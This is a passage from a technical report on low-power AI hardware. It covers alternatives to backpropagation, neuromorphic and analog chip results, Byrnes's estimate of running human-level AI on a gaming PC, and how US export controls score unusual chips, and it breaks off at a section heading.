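1. The network receives a correct example, such as a picture of a cat labelled "cat". Each layer calculates its "goodness", typically the sum of its squared outputs, and adjusts its own weights to increase it.
2. The network receives a false example, such as the same picture labelled "dog". Each layer adjusts its weights to reduce its goodness.
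3. To classify a new picture, the network tries every label and chooses the one with the highest total goodness.

A layer's goodness is the sum of its squared outputs, so outputs of 1, 2 and 0 have a goodness of 1 + 4 + 0 = 5. Each layer rescales its outputs before passing them on, so that the next layer cannot get the answer from their overall size. A layer needs no information from later layers, so faulty cells in those layers do not distort its learning. But the layers also cannot coordinate, and the original algorithm performs poorly in deep networks.

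Dupuis and colleagues improved on a later version that needs only one pass. In that version, a layer could score well just by responding strongly everywhere in the image. They rewarded differences in response between neighbouring parts of the image instead, so a uniform response scores zero. In software, their seven-layer network correctly classified 83.7% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 test, compared with 86.3% for backpropagation. When they made every weight change the same size, as a single crude pulse would, their method still scored 83.3%, while backpropagation fell to 60.7%.

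They then simulated training on analog chips, using the measured behaviour of about 2,500 real memory cells. With phase-change cells, their method matched backpropagation's accuracy of about 82% on photographs of house numbers and needed a 59th as many pulses. With more erratic memristors, it reached 84.9%, compared with 31.5% for backpropagation. Backpropagation's superiority therefore depends partly on having precise hardware.

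### Equilibrium propagation

Some physical systems, such as networks of resistors, naturally settle into the state that minimises a quantity called the energy function. Equilibrium propagation uses this settling to find the corrections. The system first settles with only the input applied. Something then nudges its output slightly towards the right answer, and the system settles again as the disturbance spreads back through the network. Each weight changes according to the difference between the two states at its own location:

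gradient ≈ (slope of F in the nudged state − slope of F in the free state) ÷ β

Here β is the strength of the nudge, F is the energy function plus β times the error, and "slope" means how fast F changes as the weight changes.

For example, take a single unit with state h, a weight w of 2, an input of 1 and a target of 3. Let the energy be ½(h − w)² and the error ½(h − 3)². The unit first settles at h = 2, where the slope of the energy with respect to w is zero. With a nudge of strength β = 0.1 towards the target, it settles at about 2.091, where that slope is about −0.091. Dividing the change in slope by 0.1 gives about −0.91, close to the error's exact slope of −1. A weaker nudge gives a better approximation, but in a real circuit noise could hide its effect.

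Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, trained a ten-layer network on 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The right category was missing from the network's top five guesses 13.2% of the time, compared with 12.2% under backpropagation. This is impressive for an alternative method, but they ran the network on GPUs and say it is unclear whether hardware could run this kind of network efficiently. Physical versions of equilibrium propagation remain very small. One difficulty is that the hardware has to remember the first state while it settles into the second, or contain two copies of the network.

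### Spike timing and random changes

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity is modelled on real synapses. A connection strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens if it fires just after. The rule uses only local information, so it suits neuromorphic chips well. But it contains no measure of error, so it learns any recurring pattern, useful or not. Adding a reward signal helps, but *NeuroTrain* (Caviglia, Marostica and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods for spiking networks, reports that reward-based versions are still limited to shallow networks and simple tasks.

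Perturbation methods treat the hardware as a black box. They change all the weights slightly at random, measure the effect on the error, and repeat. Suppose a chip raises one weight by 0.1 and lowers another by 0.1, and the error falls by 0.02. Dividing the change in error by each weight's change gives estimated gradients of −0.2 and +0.2, so the chip should move both weights further in the same directions. A single trial cannot distinguish a helpful change from a harmful one made at the same time, but the mistakes average out over many trials.

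An accurate estimate takes more trials when a network has more weights, so researchers long assumed that the method would not scale. Oripov, Dienstfrey and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms*, found that accurate estimates are often unnecessary. In simulations, a network with over a million weights learned to classify pictures of clothing as accurately as with backpropagation. The number of steps needed to reach 80% accuracy varied by less than a factor of ten across a more than thousandfold range of network sizes. But hardware that learned this way in the 1990s had only about ten weights, and pictures of clothing are far easier to learn than language.

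Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, used a related method to train a small language model from scratch with whole-number arithmetic. The model predicted text slightly better than a transformer trained with a basic form of backpropagation, at 3.40 bits per byte against 3.58 (lower is better). Each weight update drew on up to about a million altered versions of the model. The method replaces the backward pass with a very large number of forward passes, which GPUs can run in parallel but a small machine cannot.

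### What low-power hardware has learned

Renaudineau and colleagues ran one of the most advanced experiments on physical analog memory, training up to 8,064 memristors to distinguish four kinds of bear. Each weight was the difference between two memristors, and a single weak pulse to one of them raised or lowered it. Forward-forward training reached 89.5% accuracy and backpropagation 90.0%, a difference within the variation between runs. The pulses used 460 times less energy than the usual write-and-check procedure. But a conventional network, pretrained on a large collection of photographs, first reduced each picture to 32 numbers, and software did the multiplications using the memristors' measured values. A simpler one-layer version did its multiplications on the chip and averaged 69.5% accuracy.

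Digital neuromorphic chips have learned more. Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, taught the chip to recognise 40 types of object. Each step took 0.33 milliseconds and used 0.05 millijoules, 341 times less energy than a standard method on a Jetson board, though the two systems differed in algorithm as well as chip. The energy figures exclude the GPU's work of extracting the features beforehand. The chip learned by storing a new example whenever the existing ones gave no match or the wrong answer. *CLANE* (2026) takes a similar approach to recognising human actions, starting with a network that had already learned 38 of them elsewhere. Loihi 2 used 95 times less energy to learn 12 more, with a 2.6% loss in accuracy.

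Unconventional hardware has also helped to train much bigger models. In *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with 1.07 billion parameters and a 1.3-billion-parameter network that predicts surface temperatures. They used direct feedback alignment, which sends the final error to every layer through fixed random connections. A 30-watt optical device calculated the signals sent to each layer by scattering laser light, while conventional electronics did the rest of the computation. Training the language model took about 20 hours, compared with two for ordinary backpropagation. The model could process only 24 tokens at a time, and its sentences often had no logical connection.

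| Hardware | Task | Size | Result | Done by conventional computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memristors | Four kinds of bear | About 4,000 weights | 89.5% | Image features, multiplications |
| Loihi 2 | 40 types of object | One stored pattern per example kept | Within 0.8 points of the standard method | Image features |
| Loihi 2 | 12 new actions | Not comparable | 2.6% accuracy cost | Earlier training on 38 actions |
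| Light-based chip | Noisy XOR | 16-by-16 grid | 94% on training data | Not comparable |
| Optical device with a GPU | Film dialogue | 1.07 billion parameters | Poorly connected text | Most of the training |

Other recent work is further from hardware. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) simulates a light-based chip with 1,796 adjustable parameters, and *Toward On-Chip Training of Spiking Neural Networks for Dense Event-Based Vision* (2026) runs all its experiments on GPUs.

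Kimi K3 has about 700 million times as many weights as the bear classifier and about 2,600 times as many as the optically trained language model. That language model's training text contained 1.2 million tokens, while Meta used 13 million times as many for Llama 3.1. Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues concluded in *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (2024) that no alternative had matched backpropagation's scale and performance, and the later results do not change that.

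### Does low power require mortality?

*A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) argues for a strong form of Hinton's first premise, that hardware can become more efficient only by using its natural physics directly, which ties each network to the device it learned on. NorthPole and Loihi 2 are counterexamples. Both are digital chips that save energy by keeping weights near the circuits that do the arithmetic, and their owners can copy a model from one chip to another. Loihi 2 can also learn, and its owners can still copy what it has learned to another chip.

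These chips are still far less efficient than a brain, as Hinton could point out, but analog chips do not have to be mortal either. IBM's analog foundation models are trained to tolerate the errors typical of a type of chip, rather than the particular errors of one chip. Adapting to a particular chip might save more energy, because its maker could use much less precise parts, but nobody has measured how much.

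The knowledge in some mortal computers may also be easier to copy than the name suggests. Renaudineau and colleagues read the state of their memristors throughout training, so someone could write the same values to a second array and correct the remaining differences with a little more training. This would fail if the network depended on properties that nobody could measure, as networks of living neurons probably do.

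### Teaching a second device

If direct copying fails, a new device can learn to imitate the old one's outputs through distillation, the method used to repair SpikingBrain. Hinton calls this process "slow and painful" but doesn't estimate how much training it requires. The 14 billion tokens used to convert SpikingBrain 2.0 offer a rough guide. But that model began with most of its original model's weights, so a device starting from scratch would probably need far more.

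Training a mortal device on even 14 billion tokens would take over four years at 100 tokens a second. At 6,632 tokens a second, the speed at which the small Loihi 2 model read prompts, it would take 24 days, not counting the time needed to update the weights. By comparison, an 8-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights is a 4-gigabyte file, which takes about half a minute to send over a gigabit connection. The same file can be copied to a million machines, while each additional mortal device would have to be trained separately.

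Mortality is a bigger disadvantage during the original training. Thousands of digital copies can study different data and average their weight changes. Hinton says this is why chatbots know thousands of times more than any person. Mortal devices cannot do this, because the same weight change would affect each one differently. This is the strongest part of Hinton's argument, and it suggests that mortal computers would be a poor way to build a system with very broad knowledge.

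### Running a model and training one

Low-power inference would let people run models widely, but the models would still have been trained in a data centre, which regulators could inspect before the models spread. Low-power training would remove the need for the data centre as well, and might leave regulators with no such place to inspect.

Saving energy is also harder in training. Neuromorphic chips save the most when a GPU would have to fetch every weight for one user's next token, but in training a GPU uses each fetched weight for many tokens. A training step takes about six operations per weight for each token. At the 5 joules per token calculated earlier, the largest version of Llama 3.1 therefore performed about 490 billion operations per joule during training, around 120 times what Verma's H100 achieved when serving one user. IBM's 64-core analog chip, at its peak of 2.48 trillion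 operations per joule, would perform only five times as many operations per joule as the training run.

A 20-watt machine would take about 123,000 years to use the 21.6 gigawatt-hours that went into training Llama. Momeni and colleagues suggest that some physical training methods could eventually use 10,000 times less energy than GPUs. Even then, a single 20-watt machine would need 12 years to do the same training. A group of machines could finish sooner if they could combine what they learned, a requirement that would favour digital devices over mortal ones. Algorithms that learned from far fewer examples would reduce the training time more than better chips would, and the brain is a reason to think such algorithms are possible.

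The evidence supports low-power inference, at least for small models, and some further learning at low power. The bear classifier and both Loihi 2 systems began with features from a network trained elsewhere. Caviglia and colleagues likewise describe converting a network trained by backpropagation as the easiest way to get a large model onto a neuromorphic chip. Such devices could adapt to their owners or surroundings without a data centre, but they would still get their general abilities from a network trained in one.

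## Could a gaming PC run human-level AI? Byrnes's argument and the evidence since

Brain-like chips would matter less if an ordinary gaming PC were already powerful enough for very capable AI. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) gives 75% odds that one PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run human-level AI at human speed, once researchers know how to build it and have had time to refine it. Nobody can test that yet, but ordinary desktop computers now run models that outscore the best of 2023, largely because the models have improved.

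### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes defines "human-level" as able to do science as well as John von Neumann. His odds apply about three years after the method becomes widely known. He also gives 85% odds that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run such an AI at no less than a fifth of human speed. He calls all his numbers Fermi estimates, rough calculations meant to be right to within about a factor of ten.

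The RTX 4090 performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, reads its memory at 1,000 gigabytes a second and draws up to 450 watts, over 20 times as much as the brain. Byrnes reasons as follows:

1. Human-level AI needs no more computation than the brain performs.
2. That is at most about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, roughly what the card can do.
3. An adult's knowledge, once compressed, takes up at most about 10 gigabytes, which fits in the card's memory.
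4. The card can read 10 gigabytes 100 times a second, which is probably fast enough for thinking at human speed.

### The brain as an upper bound

Byrnes mostly disagrees with people who expect AI to remain less efficient than the brain for a long time because evolution had millions of lifetimes to tune the brain. He thinks a small team could find the finely tuned parts, such as the network's layout and learning settings, by trial and error. He doesn't expect AI to be far more efficient than the brain either, and guesses that leaving out functions such as smell would improve efficiency by only about a factor of two.

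Byrnes's own main doubt is that researchers may miss a principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation, and use bigger machines instead. In setting his odds, he assumes someone will find that principle within a few years, but there is little basis for that confidence.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median estimate from 108 forecasters was that AI on a par with humans would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to run five years after it was first demonstrated. That is about 3,000 times Byrnes's ceiling, even though Metaculus set a lower standard for ability.

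### How much arithmetic the brain does

Byrnes gets the figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s by adjusting Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate. He uses 10¹⁴ synapses, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, because many neurons have far fewer synapses than the large cortical cells that people usually count. At firing rates of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, synapses receive a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes each second. Byrnes allows one operation for each spike received, while Carlsmith allowed up to 100.

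He thinks even this is generous, because a computer could run the brain's algorithm directly instead of simulating its cells. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies them takes far more work. In 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to imitate the console perfectly struggled to do so on a 3-gigahertz PC, while rougher imitations had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

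Byrnes suggests that working this way might save a factor of 100, but says he is stating this "without justification". The examples show that such savings are possible, but not how large they would be for a brain, because nobody knows the brain's algorithm. A researcher who goes by Davidad argued for about 1,000 operations per synapse per second, which would raise the total to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take about 12 of the cards at full speed.

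### How much an adult knows

Byrnes starts his memory estimate from GPT-3, a 2020 language model. He guesses that it would compress to about 100 gigabytes and that it holds about 100 times as much knowledge of words and facts as any person. A person's knowledge of this kind would then take up about 1 gigabyte. He assumes it occupies at least a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. As a check, a person who permanently stored 100 bits a second for 25 years would also accumulate about 10 gigabytes.

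One commenter objected that this is circular, since it assumes a 2022 language model already holds everything human-level language requires. Another pointed to Kim Peek, a savant who reportedly memorised 9,000 books, including telephone directories. In June 2024 Byrnes conceded that 10 gigabytes was "pretty shaky" and raised his ceiling to 100 gigabytes.

The new ceiling of 100 gigabytes exceeds the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. The other 76 would have to stay in the PC's main memory, which the card can read at only about 32 gigabytes a second. Reading everything once would take over two seconds, compared with a hundredth of a second under the original estimate.

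Byrnes kept his odds unchanged. He argues that people use only a small part of their knowledge at any moment, which is why they sometimes need a friend to jog their memory. A computer could likewise keep most of its knowledge in slower memory until it was needed. This is plausible, but it works well only if the knowledge in use changes slowly, and a mixture-of-experts model can need different experts for every token.

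His other correction, which may be more serious, is that a system that keeps learning seems to need much more memory than its useful knowledge takes up, perhaps because it has to track many tentative ideas that mostly turn out to be wrong. This matters because Byrnes believes real human-level AI must keep learning while it runs. He thinks this tracking probably matters less than 1% of the time, but he is guessing about an algorithm nobody has found.

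### Sparse circuits on dense hardware

Cannell, whose argument about the brain's physical limits appeared earlier, believes that the number of synapses matters more than the amount of compressed knowledge. As Byrnes understands it, Cannell objects that compressed knowledge takes more computing resources to use. Byrnes also reports Cannell's view that training a human-level AI would take about 1,000 GPUs, because of the memory required rather than the arithmetic.

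A commenter who made a similar argument quantified the problem. A GPU reaches its advertised speed only on dense tables, in which every entry takes part in the calculation. The brain's connections are sparse, so a dense table covering 10¹⁴ synapses would need at least 10¹⁵ entries, mostly zeros. Updating them 100 times a second would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The commenter considered memory speed the more realistic limit. Without batching, the GPU must fetch about one byte for each operation, or 10¹⁴ bytes a second, which is 100 times what the card can read. Under the same assumptions, memory capacity is an even bigger problem, because 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each would fill over 4,000 cards.

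| What the AI needs | Amount | RTX 4090 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Byrnes's ceiling | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 1.2 |
| Arithmetic, dense imitation of the brain | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 1,200 |
| Memory speed, one byte per operation | 10¹⁴ bytes/s | 100 |
| Capacity, Byrnes's original ceiling | 10 GB | 1 |
| Capacity, Byrnes's corrected ceiling | 100 GB | 5 |
| Capacity, one byte per synapse | 100 TB | 4,200 |

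Byrnes replies that a program does not need to store one number per synapse. A synapse both stores and computes, so a fact used in 1,000 calculations might need 1,000 synapses, whereas a computer can store it once and reuse it. Each of the hundreds of thousands of small patches in the visual cortex probably learns to detect edges separately, while an artificial network can use one edge detector across the whole image.

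He also doubts that the brain's bulky storage saves it any computation. He estimates that the parts of the cortex that handle language and concepts perform ten times as many operations per thought as GPT-3 does when learning from a token. The commenter thought the two were roughly equal, given the uncertainties. Neither estimate suggests that knowledge takes far more computation to use when it is stored compactly, at least for language.

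Byrnes is more convincing than Cannell on facts and language, where compact models already perform well. Cannell's objection is harder to dismiss for learning from few examples, which brains still do much better. Neuromorphic hardware would help most if Cannell is right.

### Two dollars an hour

Byrnes does not think energy efficiency matters much. If a chip needed 1,000 times as much energy as the brain for the same work, it would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $2 an hour, well below his local minimum wage even with cooling included.

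This is a good answer to the claim that electricity would make human-level AI uneconomic. But 20 kilowatts is about what 44 RTX 4090s draw at full power, and far more than an ordinary wall socket can supply. A company could easily pay for that much electricity, but a robot could not carry enough batteries to supply it. Energy efficiency therefore matters much more for small or mobile machines than for the price of AI labour.

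### Training on one card

In 2025 Byrnes extended his claim to training. He predicted that a new kind of AI would need only about one consumer graphics card to learn from scratch, and a thousandth of the computation that developers used to train language models in 2022. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a largely uniform learning algorithm that can pick up anything from language to rocket design. He expects language models will never reach this level.

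His 2023 figures imply a slower process. He noted that a person takes about 20 years to become a competent engineer, so the training uses only about 20 times as much computation as a year of work. One card running at human speed would also need 20 years. Finishing in a week would take about 1,000 cards, if they could share the work efficiently.

A thousandth of GPT-3's training computation would take an RTX 4090 about six weeks at full speed. That is about 1/200 of the computation the brain would perform in 20 years at Byrnes's ceiling of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the 2025 claim requires a method that uses far less computation than the ceiling implies.

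The strongest reply in the comments was that an incomplete version of such a method would come before the complete one. Early versions would presumably be less efficient, so powerful systems would probably appear in data centres before they could run on a gaming PC. Byrnes had answered a similar point in 2023 by noting that far more people experiment on small clusters than on the largest ones. Someone could therefore discover the method on modest hardware, but once it showed promise, somebody with a large cluster would have a strong reason to scale it up.

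Another commenter pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba, match it without clearly surpassing it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Others replied that these designs may share a limitation that the brain doesn't have. A third estimate was that a training run using a human lifetime's worth of computation would cost roughly $200,000. Many organisations can afford that, so they lack the method rather than the hardware.

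### Accuracy per watt

Language models offer a more direct test of what small machines can do. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion parameters per token. The models answered about a million single questions, half from real ChatGPT conversations and most of the rest from a collection of reasoning problems. A chat answer counted as a success if a language model judged it at least as good as the answer from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model.

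They divided the share of successful answers by the average power in watts. The table shows the best local model and chip they chose for each year, with power calculated from their other figures.

| Year | Model | Chip | Successful answers | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 271 W |
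| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 171 W |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and lower power use a factor of 1.7. This measure ignores speed, so a slow chip can score well. In a separate comparison of accuracy per joule over 16 months, hardware contributed a factor of 5.9 and models a factor of about three. Hardware contributed more on this measure because newer chips also finish sooner. All the power figures come from software readings, which can be off by 10 to 15%, and they cover only the AI processor, not the whole computer.

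The headline result, that local models can handle 88.7% of the questions, is too generous. A question counted as solved if any of the 20-odd models got it right, which assumes a perfect way of choosing the best model for each question. If 20 models guessed independently on a question with ten options, at least one would be right 88% of the time. Real models make overlapping mistakes, so guessing inflates the score less than this, but the best single model's 71% is a fairer measure.

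Even that model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, would not fit on a gaming card, because its 120 billion parameters need about 60 gigabytes at 4 bits each. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B would fit easily and averaged 66.7%.

Data-centre chips also remain more efficient. With one user, Nvidia's B200 achieved 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per joule as the M4 Max. With a batch of 64, the B200's figure rose by another 11 to 20 times. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also simulated a service that sends easy questions to small local models and hard ones to a large model in the cloud. When it sent a realistic 80% of questions to the right model, the service used 64% less energy than one that sent every question to the large model. Most of that saving came from using smaller models rather than from the local chips.

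### A constant lag

Using data up to August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that an RTX 5090, a newer gaming card that costs under $2,500, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests.

Small models have improved greatly since 2023. Epoch lists the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, with a score of 31% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. In July 2025 a version of Qwen3 with 31 billion parameters scored 71%. At 4 bits per weight, this Qwen3 model takes up about 16 gigabytes and GPT-4 would take up about 900. This supports Byrnes's view that a lot of knowledge and reasoning ability fits into a small memory.

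A model loses some of its knowledge when it is shrunk further. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, at about 2 gigabytes, is small enough for many phones. It scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as OpenAI's o1-mini, but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, a broader test on which o1-mini scored 74%.

Epoch AI also tracks the best models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and finds that they have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, if the models that run on a gaming PC stay 6 to 12 months behind, they will keep improving but remain 7 to 14 points below the best models in data centres.

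The absolute level matters more for Byrnes's claim. If the lag stayed constant, a gaming PC could run human-level AI within about a year of such AI first appearing in a data centre. That is a big assumption, because at some point a model may need more knowledge than a small memory can hold, and gaming cards gain memory slowly. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, only 8 more than the 4090.

Forecasts for 2026's models are less optimistic than the earlier trend. AI Engineer (2026) summarises a talk by Ahmad Osman, who predicts that one RTX 5090 will match GLM 5.2, one of the largest open models, by late 2027. That would put the card about 18 months behind an open model. Osman founded a local-AI company, so he has a commercial interest in the prediction.

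Larger desktop machines can avoid the memory limit. Saad-Falcon and colleagues mention a Dell workstation with 748 gigabytes of memory, enough for Kimi K2.5's trillion parameters at 4 bits each. They also describe software agents that run on a $5 microcontroller, but a device that small cannot hold a capable language model, so the model must run on another machine.

### Everyday questions and long tasks

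Small models do best on ordinary conversation. Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-120B with three leading cloud models from 2025. The table shows the best cloud score on each test.

| Test | GPT-OSS-120B | Best cloud model |
|---|---|---|
| Real chat questions | 89.2% | 89.5% |
| Reasoning problems | 65.0% | 82.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 78.3% | 87.4% |
| SuperGPQA, graduate-level questions | 55.3% | 66.5% |

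The near-tie on chat probably means the questions were too easy to separate the models. Even combined, the local models solved only about 41% of the architecture and engineering problems in the reasoning set.

Long tasks are harder still, because an agent has to take many steps and recover from its own mistakes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested agents only in an extension of their study and caution that the trade-offs may differ for agents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which six models attempted real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's index. A model on a gaming PC would be unlikely to do better, since it trails the best models.

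### Ordinary chips or brain-like ones?

Small machines can answer everyday questions without brain-like chips. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran models on an iPhone 16 Pro at about 12 watts, less than the brain uses, and measured about seven times the accuracy per watt of workstation GPUs. They recommend phones only for the lightest questions.

A 20-watt laptop could plausibly run something stronger. The 31-billion-parameter Qwen3 uses about 3 billion parameters per token. Reading them from phone-type memory at 4 bits each would take about 0.09 joules per token, which would allow about 225 tokens a second on 20 watts. Verma's single-user H100 used 8 to 35 times as much energy as the same formula predicts, depending on the model. Overheads that large would cut the laptop to 6 to 28 tokens a second, still roughly reading speed or better.

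At that speed, a hard question that needs 7,000 tokens of reasoning would take between 4 and 18 minutes, and an agent's task could take many hours. More efficient chips would make the biggest difference here, especially in robots and other machines that run on batteries. A gaming PC can avoid much of the wait because it can draw hundreds of watts.

Better models have also arrived faster than brain-like hardware. Between GPT-4 and the 2025 Qwen3, the memory needed for a given score on GPQA Diamond fell at least 58-fold in about two years. Some of that gain comes from longer reasoning, which uses more energy per answer. Katti and colleagues expect analog and similar chips to take 10 to 20 years to deliver their gains.

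Ordinary chips will therefore probably run very capable AI on a desk before brain-like chips do, using hundreds of watts. Whether they can run human-level AI there depends mainly on a method that nobody has found, and Byrnes's 75% estimate seems too high given his own correction on memory. Brain-like chips could later run the same models on tens of watts if they can hold enough weights.

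## How laws that count chips and operations treat unusual hardware

US export controls restrict chips based on their performance, while AI laws in the EU and California count the computation used to train a model. Most brain-like chips fall below the export limits because they are slow. The wording of the training thresholds does not fully cover unusual arithmetic, but this has mattered little so far because developers still train capable models on GPUs.

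### How the US scores a chip

The US Commerce Department controls AI chips through an entry in its export list called 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the entry in full. It scores each chip by its total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length

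A chip's score is its theoretical peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the bit length of those operations. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and the bit length is that of the longer number being multiplied. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second therefore scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800.

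The second measure, performance density, is the score divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. It catches small, fast chips that a buyer could combine.

| Total processing performance | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | 3A090.b |

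Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt below 4,800. Above that, the entry covers gaming cards, but they can qualify for a licence exception.

Calling a chip neuromorphic does not exempt it from the entry, which has a note listing neural processors and in-memory processors among the chips it covers. *A Growing Yard*, an analysis by the Georgetown University think tank CSET, found that even an ordinary central processor would need a licence if it passed the thresholds, though the bureau may not have intended this.

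### NorthPole's score

IBM's NorthPole, which keeps a model's weights beside its arithmetic circuits, comes close to the lowest threshold. The figures for IBM's rack imply about 400 trillion 4-bit operations a second per card, so each chip scores about 1,600. The die is about 800 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 2. The chip meets none of the four conditions, because a chip with a score of 1,600 meets one only if its density is at least 3.2.

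IBM's chip falls just outside 3A090.b. It would be covered if IBM made it 50% faster on the same die, raising its score to 2,400, or if a newer manufacturing process shrank the present design to 500 square millimetres.

Putting 288 NorthPole cards in a rack does not make them controlled, because the related entries for computers depend on whether a machine contains a controlled chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, does add up the chips in a data centre. It requires a licence to export chips to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined score of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s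 or 7,500 NorthPole cards. But the requirement applies only to exports of chips that are already controlled, so a shipment of NorthPole cards would not trigger it.

The score also leaves out memory speed, which usually limits how fast a language model can serve one user. NorthPole reads its core memory at 13 terabytes a second, about four times as fast as an H100 reads its external memory, but its score is only a tenth of the H100's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added a memory test in January, when the bureau began to consider some chip exports to China case by case. To qualify, according to the law firm Pillsbury, a chip must have a score below 21,000 and DRAM traffic below 6,500 gigabytes a second. NorthPole has no external DRAM, so its traffic by this measure is zero. A chip of the same design with 13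 times the arithmetic capacity could still pass both tests.

Another provision disadvantages memory-heavy chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells factories and packaging firms to presume that a logic chip from an advanced process is a controlled data-centre chip. They can overcome the presumption if an approved designer vouches for the chip's score, or if they confirm that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. NorthPole has about 22 billion. A version with more memory could pass 30 billion without extra arithmetic circuits, and its designer would then have to vouch for a score. Morrison Foerster report that the November rule narrowed these options for designers in some countries.

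### Scoring analog chips, spikes and cells

Entry 3A090 covers integrated circuits with "digital processing units". The better reading is probably that an analog crossbar and its converters together act as a digital unit, because they take in and produce digital numbers. The bit length would then be that of the numbers entering the converters. The crossbar's maker could argue instead that its arithmetic does not count because it multiplies with voltages and currents, even though in-memory processors are on the bureau's list.

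On that reading, IBM's 64-core analog chip would score about 500, because it performs up to 63 trillion operations a second on 8-bit inputs. That is well below 1,600, but the chip's area is only 144 square millimetres. The same design on a die as large as NorthPole's would score about 2,800, with a density of 3.5, and would need a licence for some destinations. If analog arithmetic did not count, the larger chip would score close to zero.

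Some designs have no obvious bit length. Leroux and colleagues' attention circuit, for example, passes signals between crossbars as pulses of varying duration. An engineer could estimate an equivalent bit length from the noise, but the manufacturer would have a reason to choose a low one.

The density measure counts only the area of silicon with non-planar transistors, a raised design that manufacturers adopted at around 16 nanometres. A 40-nanometre memristor chip normally has none, so calculating its density would mean dividing its score by zero. Presumably only the 4,800 limit could apply to such a chip.

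Spikes are easier to count. Adding a weight when a spike arrives gives the same result as multiplying the weight by 1 and adding it, so it can count as two operations. On Loihi 2, whose messages can carry 32-bit numbers, the bit length could be 32. The 24-chip system described earlier performed roughly 5 trillion operations a second when reading prompts, or 0.2 trillion per chip. At 32 bits, that gives each chip a score of about 6.5. The chip's peak speed must be higher, but it would have to be about 250 times higher for the score to reach 1,600.

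The rule understates what event-driven chips could do. When a chip can process both dense tables and sparse ones, which are mostly zeros, the bureau counts its speed on dense tables. Richter and colleagues removed 80% of the additions from their Loihi 2 model, so a chip that skipped them perfectly could do the same work on that model as an ordinary chip with five times its score.

The entry does not cover neuron cultures because they are not integrated circuits. For comparison, the table counts each spike arriving at a synapse as two 8-bit operations.

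| Processor | Operations per second | Bit length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 trillion | 16 | 15,800 |
| NorthPole | 400 trillion | 4 | 1,600 |
| IBM's 64-core analog chip | 63 trillion | 8 | 500 |
| Loihi 2, at its measured speed | 0.2 trillion | 32 | 6.5 |
| 200,000 neurons | Up to 0.004 trillion | 8 (assumed) | Up to 0.03 |
| Human brain | 20 to 2,000 trillion | 8 (assumed) | 160 to 16,000 |

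By this count, the brain scores somewhere between a tenth of the lowest threshold and about the score of one H100. A chip that worked as well as a brain could therefore be exempt, though no chip comes close.

### The old entry for "neural computers"

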